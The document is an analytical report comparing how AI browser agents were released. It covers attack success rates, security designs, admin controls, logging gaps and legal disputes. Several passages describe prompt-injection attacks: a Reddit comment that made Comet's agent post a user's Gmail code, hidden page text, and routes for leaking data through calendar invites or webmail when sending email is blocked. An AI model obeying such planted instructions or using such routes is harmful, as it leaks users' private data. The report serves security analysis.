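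The card also reports tests against attackers that could adapt, but none in a browser. In coding tasks, an attacker trained on the test scenarios succeeded in 12.8% of attempts even with the probes on, and at least once in 36 of 40 scenarios. In desktop tasks, a similar attacker succeeded only twice in 2,800 attempts. Browsing is more like operating a desktop than writing code, so the browser result of zero may be close to the truth, but Anthropic hasn't shown that it would hold against an attacker who studied Fable 5.1 in a browser.

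Anthropic also relaxed its limits. Claude may now approve its own lower-risk actions, and does so by default in the extension's side panel. *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork* says Claude still asks before making purchases or sharing personal data. Anthropic says that under another setting, "Skip all approvals", nothing automatically checks the agent's actions.

Anthropic used to block Claude in Chrome from financial sites but now allows access with the user's permission. *Use Claude in Chrome safely* gives no reason for the change and, a little oddly, still strongly advises people not to manage financial accounts with the extension. OpenAI loosened its limits in much the same way, but Anthropic published attack tests with its main change, the move to automatic approval.

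### Google's agent in Chrome

Google took longer to release its Chrome agent. It previewed the agent in September 2025, according to *Google details security measures for Chrome’s agentic features*, and published the security design on 8 December, before subscribers could use the agent.

The design assumes that hostile text will sometimes mislead the model that plans the agent's actions. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes how Google tries to contain the damage:

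1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action, such as adding a shirt to a basket.
2. A second model, the User Alignment Critic, receives a description of the action but not the web page. It approves the action if it serves the user's request and vetoes it otherwise.
3. After a veto, the planner tries again. If it keeps failing, it can hand the task back to the user.

Google based the critic partly on CaMeL, the design that separates a planning model from untrusted text. Unlike CaMeL's planner, Google's is given the web page, so Chrome's agent can handle unexpected pages, but the guarantee is weaker. If the user asks the agent to buy a shirt, the critic can stop it from opening the user's email. The critic is less able to stop a planted instruction from making the agent choose a worse shirt, because adding a shirt to the basket is what the user asked for.

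Google's second main protection limits which websites the agent can use during a task. A gate that is also never given untrusted content determines whether each site is relevant. The full design has one list of sites the agent may only read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to buy a recipe's ingredients, the recipe site belongs on the first list and the grocery shop on the second. Hidden text on the recipe page could still affect the shopping, but it couldn't lead the agent to the user's bank.

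Relevance is a better test than the one used for "Auto approve" in OpenAI's cloud browser, because it should keep an agent buying a tent out of Gmail. The test helps less if the user also wants to email the result to a friend, since Gmail is then part of the task. Google also began with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act, and planned to adjust it based on how people used the agent.

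Some of Chrome's other checks don't depend on a model's judgement. The browser has a list of sensitive sites, including banks and medical services, and asks the user before the agent opens one. Chrome allows a web address that the model composes only if the address is already publicly known, which should block the method ShadowLeak used to send data out. The checks on purchases and messages are less certain. Parker writes that the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or leave the last step to the user.

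Google released the agent, called auto browse, on 28 January 2026 as a preview for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that users could ask it to fill in forms, log in to websites and make purchases. With the user's approval, Chrome could sign in with saved passwords without showing them to the model. OpenAI had barred Atlas's agent from using saved passwords and did not offer a similar feature for dots until December 2026, about ten months after Google.

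Google moved slowly on most others. When auto browse reached Android phones in August 2026, Google still offered it only to paying subscribers in the United States. Google had built automated attackers to test the agent and offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for breaking its boundaries. But Parker gave no attack success rate, so readers can't judge how often the design fails.

### Comet and Brave's findings

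Perplexity widened access fastest. It launched Comet to subscribers on its most expensive plan and to people it invited, then made the browser free for everyone in early October 2025, less than three months later.

Between those dates, researchers at Brave, which makes a competing browser, showed that a web page could take control of Comet's agent. They put instructions in a Reddit comment and asked Comet to summarise the page. The agent found the user's email address, opened Gmail to read a one-time login code, and posted both in a reply where the attacker could see them.

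Perplexity's head of communications, Jesse Dwyer, said the company had fixed the flaw, according to TechCrunch's *Anthropic launches a Claude AI agent that lives in Chrome*. But Brave, which had already found Perplexity's first fix incomplete, added after publishing its report that further testing had shown the flaw was still not fully fixed.

Both companies may have believed what they said. A developer can block the exact attack in a report and call it fixed, while the researcher finds that another wording still works. ZombieAgent got around OpenAI's repair of ShadowLeak in a similar way. Brave had a commercial interest in making a rival look unsafe, but its demonstration was specific enough for others to check, and Perplexity acknowledged the flaw by issuing repairs.

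Perplexity made Comet free about six weeks after Brave's report. Later in October, Brave described another attack, in which text too faint for a person to notice misled Comet when the user took a screenshot. Perplexity responded that month that it used classifiers to look for hostile instructions, reminded the model to keep to the user's request, and had Comet ask for approval before sensitive actions. It later released BrowseSafe, a detector that other developers could use.

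These measures are sensible and similar to the other companies', but most came after Comet was open to everyone. They also didn't stop LayerX's puzzle game, which Mascellino reports worked on both Comet and Atlas.

### The releases compared

OpenAI has two columns in the table because it staged Operator and Atlas so differently.

| | Claude in Chrome | Chrome's auto browse | Comet | Operator | Atlas's agent |
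|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First users | 1,000 Max subscribers, August 2025 | AI Pro and Ultra subscribers, January 2026 | Max subscribers and invited users, July 2025 | US Pro subscribers, January 2025 | Plus, Pro and Business subscribers, October 2025 |
| Default access to signed-in accounts | The user's logins, on permitted sites | The user's logins, on sites relevant to the task | The user's logins | None until the user logs in | The user's logins, unless the user picks logged-out mode |
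| Blocked categories | Financial, adult and piracy sites; financial sites later allowed with permission | None announced, but asks before banking and medical sites | None announced | Tasks such as bank transfers and share trading | None announced, but should pause on sensitive sites if the tab is inactive |
| Purchases | Asks first | Tries to ask or hand over | Asks before sensitive actions | Asks first, and the user enters card details | Trained to ask before many important actions |
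| Injection rate published before wider release | 11.2% at the pilot, 1.4% at the first expansion | None | None | 23% of 31 scenarios | None |
| Time to wider access | 3 months to all of Max, 4 to all paid plans, 12 to general availability | Still limited to US subscribers on Android after 7 months | Under 3 months to everyone, free | 6 months to Plus and Team, as ChatGPT agent | Retired after about 10 months |

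"General availability" means different things in the last row. Anthropic uses it for a product limited to paying customers, while Perplexity released Comet free to everyone. A free release exposes many more people to prompt injection, including some who have never heard of it.

The Operator column shows that OpenAI staged that agent's permissions about as cautiously as anyone. It was less cautious with Atlas, even though it knew more about prompt injection by then and attackers had more to gain from the product.

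### Did slower releases come with better evidence?

Anthropic published security test results at most stages of its agent's expansion. It reported an attack success rate when it admitted 1,000 people, a better rate when it admitted the rest of its Max subscribers, and results from harder attacks when it let the agent approve its own actions. The exception was December 2025, when it opened the agent to all paid plans without publishing new figures.

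Google was at least as slow and published no rate. It did publish a detailed design, which is useful evidence of another kind. Outsiders can reason about a rule that stops the agent from opening unrelated websites, much as they can check the limits on a payment token. But a model decides which sites are relevant, and it takes testing to find out how often that model is wrong.

OpenAI, by contrast, released Dots to all Pro subscribers on the first day, with more published testing than any of its earlier agents had. A company can therefore test thoroughly and release quickly, or release slowly and keep its results private. Neither a slow release nor published testing can replace the other, because a slow release limits how many people a mistake can hurt, while published tests let outsiders judge whether a mistake is likely.

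Anthropic's models also did better in a test that Gray Swan ran on several companies' agents. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 1.0% of cases and against Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9.2%. GPT-6 Astra's 8.5% came from a Gray Swan set of almost the same size, so the figures are probably close to comparable. Anthropic's lead can't come from the slow release alone, because it also trained its models heavily against these attacks. However, Anthropic has the lowest rates and has been the most willing to publish them, and the other companies might publish theirs more readily if they were better.

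### Competition and timing

The releases came close together. Perplexity released Comet in July 2025, and Anthropic began its Claude pilot in August. Google previewed its agent in September, Perplexity made Comet free in October, and OpenAI launched Atlas less than three weeks later. Anthropic expanded access in November and December, and Google released its agent in January 2026. eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* (2025) called Anthropic's pilot a cautious step into the "AI browser wars", and *Chrome takes on AI browsers with tighter Gemini integration* presented Google's release as a response to its new rivals.

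Competition is a plausible explanation. A browser is hard to displace once people have moved their bookmarks and passwords into it, so a company that waits may lose users for years. Anthropic came close to saying this in August 2025, when it called browser-using AI "inevitable" and wrote that the arrival of other agents made its safety work especially urgent. But it was also explaining why it was releasing a product with an 11.2% failure rate.

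Another explanation also fits these dates: models from several companies became good enough to operate a website at about the same time, and each company may have released an agent once it had one that worked. Anthropic's November expansion coincided with Opus 4.5, which resisted attacks better than its predecessors, and came a month after Atlas. Both could have influenced the decision, and the public record doesn't show which mattered more.

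Some of the evidence suggests the companies were not simply racing each other. Anthropic kept its pilot at 1,000 people while Perplexity made Comet available worldwide and OpenAI launched Atlas. Google, which had the most widely used browser and perhaps the most to lose, waited until January. In August 2026, Anthropic announced general availability one day after OpenAI let its cloud browser sign in to websites, far too soon to have been a response.

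Competition probably explains the timing of the companies' launches better than the limits they chose. All four said their agents would ask before important actions such as purchases, even though a rival could have advertised an agent that never interrupted. They differed more on test results, which are easy to publish but can embarrass a company if a competitor's are better. Perplexity, which Amazon later sued over Comet's shopping, had less to protect than Google and more need to attract users quickly. That may be why it accepted more risk, but the company has not given that explanation.

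### Why four companies are too few

Comparing thefts at the slower and faster companies might show whether cautious staging prevented any harm, but nobody has published a count of thefts for any of them.

Even a count of thefts at the four companies wouldn't settle whether widening permissions slowly prevents them. Suppose Anthropic and Google are classed as slow and Perplexity and OpenAI as fast, and thefts come to light only at the two fast companies. If thefts struck two of the four at random, they would hit that pair one time in six, which is too often to rule out chance by the usual scientific standards.

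The companies also differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause of any difference in harm. Comet had free users, while Claude in Chrome had paying ones, who might be more careful or have more worth stealing. A product with ten times as many users will tend to have more victims even if each task is equally safe, and will attract more attackers and researchers. The models and safeguards differ too, so if Claude's users suffered less, the reason could be the year-long rollout, the probes, the blocked bank websites or a better model.

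The slower companies could also learn from the faster ones' mistakes. Anthropic started its pilot the week after Brave disclosed a security flaw in Comet, and Google had seen several months of attacks on other companies' browsers before it released its own agent. If every company had waited, there would have been fewer mistakes to learn from, and waiting might have helped less.

The three companies' agents were also vulnerable to the same demonstrated attack, even though Anthropic expanded its release carefully over a year, Google had a detailed security design, and Perplexity released Comet quickly and for free. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes how a hostile browser extension could manipulate Claude in Chrome and the agents in Chrome and Comet.

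A single company could learn more from its own users than anyone can from comparing the four companies. If Anthropic had admitted people at random from its 2025 waitlist, it could have compared the number of account thefts among people who had the agent and people still waiting, since the two groups would have been similar in other respects. But there were so few attacks on the web at the time that it would have needed far more than 1,000 people to see a difference.

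## What administrators allow in organizations

A company that buys ChatGPT for its staff can widen an agent's permissions more slowly than OpenAI does. ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu, the university plan, give administrators settings that members can't change. Many of these customers employ security staff and have a lot to lose, so their choices should be good evidence of how informed buyers judge the risk. But most of those choices are private, so outsiders can usually see only which settings OpenAI offers and which are on by default.

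### Roles, apps and websites

Administrators can use role-based access control, which assigns permissions to roles rather than individuals, to give an agent to the sales team but not the finance team, for example. Enterprise customers could restrict ChatGPT agent this way, and later they could also restrict apps and ChatGPT Work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026), a member with several custom roles has a permission if any of them grants it. An employee whose finance role turns the agent off can therefore still use it if another role, perhaps for a joint project, turns it on.

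For connected apps, OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps* describes separate settings for who can use an app, what the app can do, and when ChatGPT asks for approval. In many apps, administrators can allow read actions and turn off write actions. They can also decide in advance how to handle new actions a developer adds, such as a sending tool in an app that could only search when the company reviewed it. The most permissive approval setting, "Allow all actions", isn't in the standard menu for a whole workspace, though some individual apps offer it.

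Administrators gained control over websites more slowly. In September 2025, Enterprise customers had to ask OpenAI to block ChatGPT agent from a website. A year later, administrators could block sites themselves in the desktop app's built-in browser and the Chrome extension. According to OpenAI's *Manage browser and computer use in your Enterprise workspace*, they can also block every site except those on an approved list, forbid uploads or downloads, and stop employees from saving "Always allow" approvals.

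Administrators can easily get these rules wrong. ChatGPT applies policies from top to bottom, and an administrator can mark one so that ChatGPT skips everything below it. If a marked policy for the marketing team comes before the company-wide policy that blocks the bank's website, the block doesn't apply to marketing. Digital Matters found that the browser's site rules don't cover Computer Use, so it needs its own restrictions on desktop apps.

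OpenAI documents less administrator control over the cloud browser. Its help page describes per-user site settings and says only that availability "may depend on workspace permissions". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu*, an index of guides, lists an administrator guide for dots on access, computer capabilities, connected apps and messaging.

### What the logs leave out

Enterprise and Edu customers can export records of ChatGPT use through what OpenAI now calls its Compliance Platform. According to OpenAI, the records for ChatGPT agent included the conversation but not the agent's individual actions, such as using the browser or sending requests to apps. If a hostile page had led the agent to a private email, an investigator would have found the employee's request and the agent's reply, but no entry for the page or the email.

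Atlas produced no such records. Records for connected apps can now include the request and information about the response, but OpenAI tells customers to confirm what each app's records cover before relying on them. The Chrome extension has no separate full record of browser actions. Digital Matters reports that OpenAI stores this activity only when it becomes part of a chat, for example as page text or a screenshot.

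Even a large company's security staff can't find a leak that nobody recorded, which makes the lack of known thefts less reassuring.

### Defaults at each launch

OpenAI usually gave new agents to individuals and small businesses before large organisations, or turned them off by default for the latter.

| Product | Individual plans | Business | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT agent | Plus and Pro from 17 July 2025 | Available from 17 July 2025, when the plan was called Team | Available from 8 August 2025, off by default |
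| Atlas | Available to everyone | On by default | Off by default |
| App directory, December 2025 | Available to all logged-in users | On by default | Off by default |
| ChatGPT Work | Pro from 9 July 2026, Plus within days | Within days of 9 July 2026 | Off for a two-week preview, then on automatically |
| Dots | Pro from 29 September 2026, Plus from 2 December | Premium from 29 September 2026 | A beta that administrators could enable, then on by default by 2 December 2026 |

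Computer Use on Windows followed the same pattern on 29 May 2026, when OpenAI announced in its *ChatGPT Business release notes* (2026) that Business users could have Codex operate Windows apps. Enterprise customers had to ask their OpenAI representative to turn it on, though OpenAI listed the feature for Enterprise plans 13 days later.

One explanation is that OpenAI thought the agents were too risky to give a large company's staff without someone's explicit decision. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* supports this, as it told workplace customers to try the browser with low-risk data and keep regulated, confidential and production data out of it. But OpenAI turned Atlas on for every Business workspace without asking an administrator, and offered it to individuals for everyday browsing, although their medical letters and bank statements are confidential too. If risk was the reason for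 the Enterprise default, OpenAI gave less protection to the people least able to assess that risk.

### Contracts and compliance

The other explanation is that Enterprise defaults come from contracts and regulation. Most of the gaps OpenAI listed for Atlas were contractual or regulatory. The browser was outside the scope of the company's security certifications, it couldn't keep data in a chosen region, and OpenAI's existing compliance commitments to Enterprise customers didn't cover it. A hospital or bank might be unable to use such a product even if nobody attacked it. OpenAI's *New tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* describes logging tools for customers in finance, health care, law and government, who have to meet audit requirements.

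OpenAI also left harmless features off by default for these customers. In March 2026, it did this for Enterprise with GPT-5.3 Instant, an update that it said improved tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. Large customers probably wanted time to check any change, even one that posed no security risk, before their staff saw it.

The difference between Business and Enterprise also fits this explanation better, because the same hostile email can mislead an agent on either plan. A large company may have more to steal, but its contracts and its need to approve new software explain the different defaults more simply.

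Compliance doesn't explain every default, though. In March 2026, OpenAI added write actions to its Google and Microsoft apps for Enterprise, but left those actions off even if an administrator had already enabled the app. In August, it let ChatGPT Work start a task when a new email arrived. Work itself was on by default, but an Enterprise administrator had to allow these email triggers first. OpenAI therefore seems to have wanted someone to decide deliberately whether the agent could write to apps or be started by outsiders. These settings are better evidence of its view of the risk than the defaults for whole products.

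Large customers do not always require a cautious default. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome admin controls* states that the browser built into the Claude desktop app is on by default for Enterprise plans.

OpenAI's Enterprise defaults have become more permissive. In 2025, ChatGPT agent stayed off until an administrator turned it on. A year later, Work turned on automatically after two weeks unless an administrator opted out, and dots were on by default about nine weeks after their launch.

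This makes it harder to treat an enabled agent as a sign that a customer approved it. OpenAI's release notes don't give the share of workspaces that turned on ChatGPT agent, Atlas or write actions, and no public survey appears to give it either. OpenAI could probably count these workspaces, since it already shows customers how their adoption compares with an industry median. The most useful figures would be how many administrators turned a permission on and how many turned one off.

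### Gartner's advice to block AI browsers

Some outside advisers were much more cautious than OpenAI. In December 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner published the report *Cybersecurity Must Block AI Browsers for Now*. Thurrott's *Gartner* quotes the report's advice that security chiefs block "all AI browsers in the foreseeable future".

Prompt injection was only one of Gartner's reasons, and several of the others would remain even if it were fully prevented. Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* also lists the risks that agents will reason badly and do the wrong thing, lose passwords to phishing sites, or make expensive mistakes when buying for the company. Gartner was also concerned that employees would have the browser complete their cybersecurity training for them.

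News reports of Gartner's advice describe ways an agent could cause harm but not how often this has happened. The advice is therefore an expert judgement about what could go wrong, much like Willison's argument about the lethal trifecta. Gartner also has an incentive to be cautious, because a client that suffers a theft after following its advice will blame Gartner, while one that misses some convenience probably won't.

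A UK government agency also flagged AI browsers as a potential threat, according to *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*, APH Networks' repost of a PCMag article. *Gartner* (2025), a University of Hong Kong notice, repeated Gartner's advice on 16 December along with a recommendation to assess the risks and set strict policies. Neither source shows how many organisations blocked the browsers.

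Other security practitioners called blanket bans unsustainable, according to a summary by AllMind AI, and preferred to assess each AI service and introduce it under supervision. A ban at work can also push employees towards their personal accounts. According to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, Enterprise customers can stop people from connecting supported apps to a personal ChatGPT workspace if the app account uses the organisation's email domain, though an employee could still copy text from one account to the other.

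Blocking a type of browser has also become less effective. A company that followed Gartner's advice in 2025 could keep Atlas off its computers and let everyone use Chrome. Now that the ChatGPT extension works in Chrome, the company would have to block or restrict the extension too.

### Reading email without sending it

An administrator who wants some of an agent's benefits might let it read email but not send any. Suppose a company sets this limit in its email app, and its employees also use ChatGPT's browser and other connected apps.

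The rule removes the most direct way for an attacker to get data out of the mailbox. It also stops the agent from using the email app to send phishing messages to colleagues from an address they trust.

Even if the agent is banned from sending email, an attacker can still use it to steal data. In an example from OpenAI, a user asks ChatGPT agent to check their calendar and recent emails and find a restaurant for a group dinner. A malicious comment on a web page contains instructions to find a password reset code in Gmail and send it to the attacker's website. OpenAI's check on outgoing data might stop this.

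| Remaining harm | How it could happen | What else the administrator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Theft through a website | The agent enters private text on the attacker's page | Let the agent open only approved sites |
| Theft through another app | The agent puts private text in a calendar invitation to an outsider | Turn off write actions in that app too |
| Sending from webmail | The agent opens the mailbox in a browser and presses "Send" | Block the webmail site and restrict Computer Use |
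| Hidden messages | The agent moves a security warning or marks it as read | Turn off every write action in the email app |
| A false summary | The agent reports new bank details for a supplier, and an employee pays the attacker | Have staff confirm new bank details by phone |

Since April 2026, ChatGPT's Outlook apps have been able to create events on shared calendars, attach small files to those events, and send email from a shared mailbox. Administrators can easily overlook the calendar. If they turn off only the "send" action, an agent may still be able to deliver the same file by attaching it to an event. Lockdown Mode closes many of these routes, but it also disables much of what makes an agent useful.

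No setting in ChatGPT reliably prevents the harm from the false summary, because the employee makes the payment. If staff trust the agent's summaries and stop opening the original messages, this harm could become more likely, even though the agent can't change anything.

### What individuals lack

An individual subscriber can block websites in the cloud browser and choose when apps require approval, but can also change those rules in the middle of a task. An employee who wants the agent to open a blocked site has to persuade an administrator, who is less likely to be in a hurry and may ask for a reason.

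Individuals also have nobody else to review the agent's work. ChatGPT agent kept its screenshots and browsing history in the user's conversation, which in one respect gave individuals more detail than the company logs did. But few people would look through the screenshots from a restaurant search that seemed to go well.

Small organisations have only some of the controls that larger ones have. Business administrators can turn an app off for everyone, but they can't allow it for selected roles, and they don't have the Compliance Platform. Digital Matters suggests that they use Chrome's extension policy to block ChatGPT from sites such as payroll systems and donor databases.

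A parent is the closest equivalent to an administrator in a family. OpenAI said that when it launched the cloud browser, parents could turn it off for a teenager's linked account. The company described no similar arrangement for an adult who helps an elderly relative with email and banking.

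## Whether a permission can be withdrawn

An administrator can take an agent away from employees by changing a setting. OpenAI could take its agents away from everyone, because they depend on models that run on its servers. The company's policy of iterative deployment assumes that it would be willing to do so if a step went badly.

A permission may become harder to withdraw as people come to depend on it. A merchant pays programmers to connect its shop, a developer designs an app around a write tool, and a user forgets how to do a chore by hand. Each month, withdrawing the permission would hurt more people and cost OpenAI more revenue. This dependence, which economists call lock-in, could lead a company to keep a permission it would never have granted had it known the risk.

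### The end of Instant Checkout

Instant Checkout could have created lock-in, because OpenAI required each merchant to build three separate connections, beginning with a product feed, before ChatGPT could sell its goods. *OpenAI Built In-Chat Checkout for AI Commerce* (Vaughn, 2026) dates the launch to 29 September 2025, with Etsy as the first partner and more than a million Shopify merchants to follow. In mid-February 2026 the trade press was still describing growth, as in Digital Commerce 360's *OpenAI expands agentic commerce push* (2026). OpenAI removed the feature on 4 March, just over five months after launch.

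Few of the promised merchants had joined by then. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports that the news site The Information counted only a dozen Shopify merchants using it, while Shopify had told Forrester a month earlier that the number was closer to 30 and rising. Shopify has millions of merchants, so the difference hardly matters. Neither count includes sellers on Etsy, many of whom could take orders without building anything themselves.

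At first, OpenAI used the words "temporary" and "scale back". On 24 March it told CNBC that the initial version "did not offer the level of flexibility that we aspire to provide". Merchants would use their own checkouts, and OpenAI would focus on helping people find products.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a sales total. The most useful figure came from Walmart, which said the share of shoppers who went on to buy was three times lower for products sold inside ChatGPT than for those that required a click through to its website. The checkout may not explain the whole gap, since people who click through may already be keener to buy, and Walmart would rather have shoppers on its own site. But Forrester's consumer surveys also found that use of Instant Checkout stayed low from its launch until it ended. ChatGPT also sometimes showed items that the merchant had sold out of.

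OpenAI's partnership with Amazon may also have been a reason for the removal. The companies announced it five days earlier, on 27 February, and it included a $50 billion investment by Amazon. Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce* speculates that Instant Checkout might return as a form of Amazon's "Buy" button. The timing is the only evidence of a connection, and poor sales are enough to explain the decision.

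Merchants kept some of what they had built. The Agentic Commerce Protocol survived, and Vaughn reports that it now underlies apps that Target, DoorDash, Instacart and Uber offer inside ChatGPT. Microsoft had also adopted it in January for purchases in its Copilot assistant. Shopify continued to send its merchants' product listings to ChatGPT. Most merchants with apps in ChatGPT sent customers to their own websites to pay, according to Forrester, though Instacart let customers complete their purchases in the chat. According to RetailWire, Walmart's app links to a customer's Walmart account and uses Walmart's own payment system.

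OpenAI removed Instant Checkout because it was unpopular, which shows that it can drop a feature within months if few people use it and merchants can take orders elsewhere. This is weak evidence that it could do the same over a safety problem. A security flaw does the most damage in a heavily used feature, which is also the kind OpenAI would lose the most by removing.

Removing Instant Checkout may even have left users with riskier ways to buy. It had limited who could sell and how much they could charge. After March, ChatGPT agent and Atlas's agent could still fill in orders on ordinary shopping sites, where they might read hostile text and the user had to supply a real card number.

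### Closing a product and keeping the permission

OpenAI can shut down a product and still let its other agents do what that product did. Withdrawing the permission would mean barring all of its agents from doing it. News reports of a shutdown can easily give the impression that OpenAI has done both.

Atlas is the clearest example. OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* gave users about 30 days' notice of Atlas's closure, from 9 July to 9 August 2026, and said agentic browsing would move to ChatGPT and Codex. It promised that the new versions would handle several tabs, downloads and account logins. Atlas's agent had not been able to download files, so the closure came with a wider permission. *OpenAI's Browser Isn't Dead, It Just Moved To The ChatGPT App* (Bonifacic, 2026) fairly describes the change as a move.

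OpenAI gave no safety reason for closing Atlas. It mentioned security in the notice only as a reason for users to stop using a browser that would no longer receive updates.

| Product closed | Date | What happened to the permission |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | August 2025 | ChatGPT agent kept the browser and added connectors and a terminal |
| Instant Checkout | 4 March 2026 | Agents could still fill in orders on websites; OpenAI brought back payment tokens with Wallet in November |
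| ChatGPT agent | Between June and September 2026 | ChatGPT Work's cloud browser replaced it, at first without sign-in |
| Atlas | 9 August 2026 | The desktop app and Chrome extension took over signed-in browsing and could also download files |

When OpenAI closed Atlas, users' bookmarks, open tabs and history didn't transfer automatically, and people had to sign in to their websites again, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement*. Anyone who had exported their saved passwords then had to delete the file, because the passwords in it were readable. OpenAI couldn't guarantee that it would recover data for people who had missed the deadline.

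OpenAI was willing to inconvenience people who had moved all their browsing to Atlas, which counts somewhat against the worry about lock-in. But those who used Atlas for its agent could carry on elsewhere. If OpenAI withdrew a permission for safety reasons, they would have no replacement, and the company might have to act within hours instead of giving a month's notice.

### Amazon, United Airlines and the banks

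Companies other than OpenAI can also take a permission away. If a shop refuses to serve an agent, the agent can't buy anything there, even if it has permission to shop anywhere.

United Airlines announced on 11 November 2026, two days before OpenAI launched Wallet, that it would block AI agents from buying tickets and managing reservations. *United to block customers from using AI agents, citing cyber threats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the ban covers United's website and apps and bookings through travel agencies and fare-comparison services. United warned that customers who share their passwords with agents might expose private information, and that agents might make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend frequent-flyer miles. It also argued that agents could break federal rules, such as the requirement that a person confirm at check-in that their bags contain no explosives.

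The last argument is strong for check-in, because an agent can't check what is in a suitcase, but much weaker for comparing fares or choosing a seat. OpenAI's secure sign-in form partly addresses the concern about passwords, but not the concern about account misuse. United presumably also prefers customers to visit its own pages, where it can sell them upgrades.

Amazon also stops agents from buying on its platform, and the broker Schwab and the bank JPMorgan are blocking them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Wallet lets its AI agents shop without seeing your card*. Steele notes that Amazon acted against Meta's assistant, Muse, almost as soon as it appeared. Bank of America has been milder, telling customers never to give an agent their user ID and password.

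OpenAI's help page for the cloud browser no longer includes the limits that Operator had on banking. A bank that blocks agents restores some of that protection for its own customers, whether or not they want it. Customers of other banks still depend on OpenAI's safeguards.

### How a website recognises an agent

To block an agent, a website has to distinguish it from a human visitor, which can be difficult. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, had ChatGPT agent visit a test page and recorded the request it sent. The line that normally identifies the browser described an ordinary copy of Chrome on a Mac.

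The agent had identified itself elsewhere in the request, with a digital signature. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Web Bot Auth*, describes the method, which works like this for ChatGPT:

1. OpenAI keeps one cryptographic key secret and publishes a matching public key at a fixed address.
2. Whenever the agent requests a page, OpenAI's software uses the secret key to sign details such as the website's domain, the page and the time.
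3. The website, or a security company that filters its traffic, checks the signature against the public key.
4. If the signature is valid, the website knows that the request came from ChatGPT and can apply whatever rule its owner has chosen.

Someone who copied the signature couldn't use it to request a different page, because it covers the original page's address. In Willison's test, it also expired after an hour. He called this a "rock-solid way" to identify traffic from the agent.

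A valid signature identifies the company behind the agent but not the reason for a request. If hidden text tricks a dot into ordering the wrong thing, OpenAI's software signs that request like any other.

The signature doesn't identify the customer either. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* points out that an agent acts for many users, unlike a crawler that collects pages for one company. A shop that traces a fraud to ChatGPT might therefore have to block every ChatGPT user or none. *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a partial solution called a hashed user ID. This scrambled code lets a website act against one account without learning whose it is.

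### Why OpenAI asks to be let in

Wallet pays through shops' ordinary checkouts, so a firewall built to block bots can stop a purchase the customer has already approved. When OpenAI announced Wallet, it told businesses to make sure they weren't inadvertently blocking agents. According to PyTorchKR's *OpenAI, 에이전트가 실제 카드번호 없이 결제하는 ChatGPT Wallet 출시* (2026), OpenAI asks merchants in its playbook to check that their firewalls accept signed requests and that their fraud systems read the user information sent with each one.

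OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives instructions for several security services and encourages partner sites to let the verified browser through sign-in and checkout. The request is reasonable, because customers want their orders to go through and merchants that can recognise real ChatGPT traffic can better turn away impostors.

But a merchant's old decision can carry over to a new agent. The security firms Akamai and HUMAN still list the cloud browser as "ChatGPT Agent", and one of Cloudflare's rules lists it as "ChatGPT Operator". A shop that admitted ChatGPT agent in 2025, which handed the browser to the user at the payment page, may therefore admit its successor without anyone reconsidering the rule. A shop that blocked the old agent may likewise still block the new one.

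Merchants can reverse this decision by changing a setting, which is far easier than recovering the cost of building for Instant Checkout. Whether they will want to depends on how much they sell through agents. *Getting Your Product Into ChatGPT Isn't The Hard Part* (Jarboe, 2026) reports that AI shopping orders on Shopify have risen 15-fold, though such growth is easy from a very small base. If it continues, shops that block agents will lose significant income, and so will OpenAI's partners if the company ever suspends purchases. After Instant Checkout, Forrester advised merchants not to rely entirely on one digital channel.

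### Amazon v. Perplexity

A company that can't keep an agent out by technical means may go to court. Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, whose agent shops in customers' Amazon accounts. The trial judge found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, by getting around Amazon's bot detection. In March 2026 Amazon won a preliminary injunction that barred the agent from those accounts while the case continued.

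The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on who was accessing Amazon's computers. To win, Amazon had to show that Perplexity had intentionally accessed them without authorisation, but the judges decided that the agent was a tool and that the person using it did the accessing. Amazon's claim under California law failed for the same reason.

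Comet runs on the user's own computer and requests pages from Amazon like any other browser. Its agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions but never contact Amazon directly. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions did not by itself amount to entering Amazon's systems.

The appeals court also considered the public interest, writing that the injunction "would impair consumer choice", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider and called Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. That sent the dispute back to the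 trial court, which has yet to decide it. Amazon may still set rules for agents in its terms of service.

OpenAI's Chrome extension resembles Comet, because it works in a browser on the user's computer. But the cloud browser and the dots' browsers run on remote computers that OpenAI provides, and those computers contact the shop's website directly. Amazon could argue that OpenAI itself is then accessing its systems, and OpenAI could reply that the user is still giving the instructions. The ruling doesn't settle who would be right.

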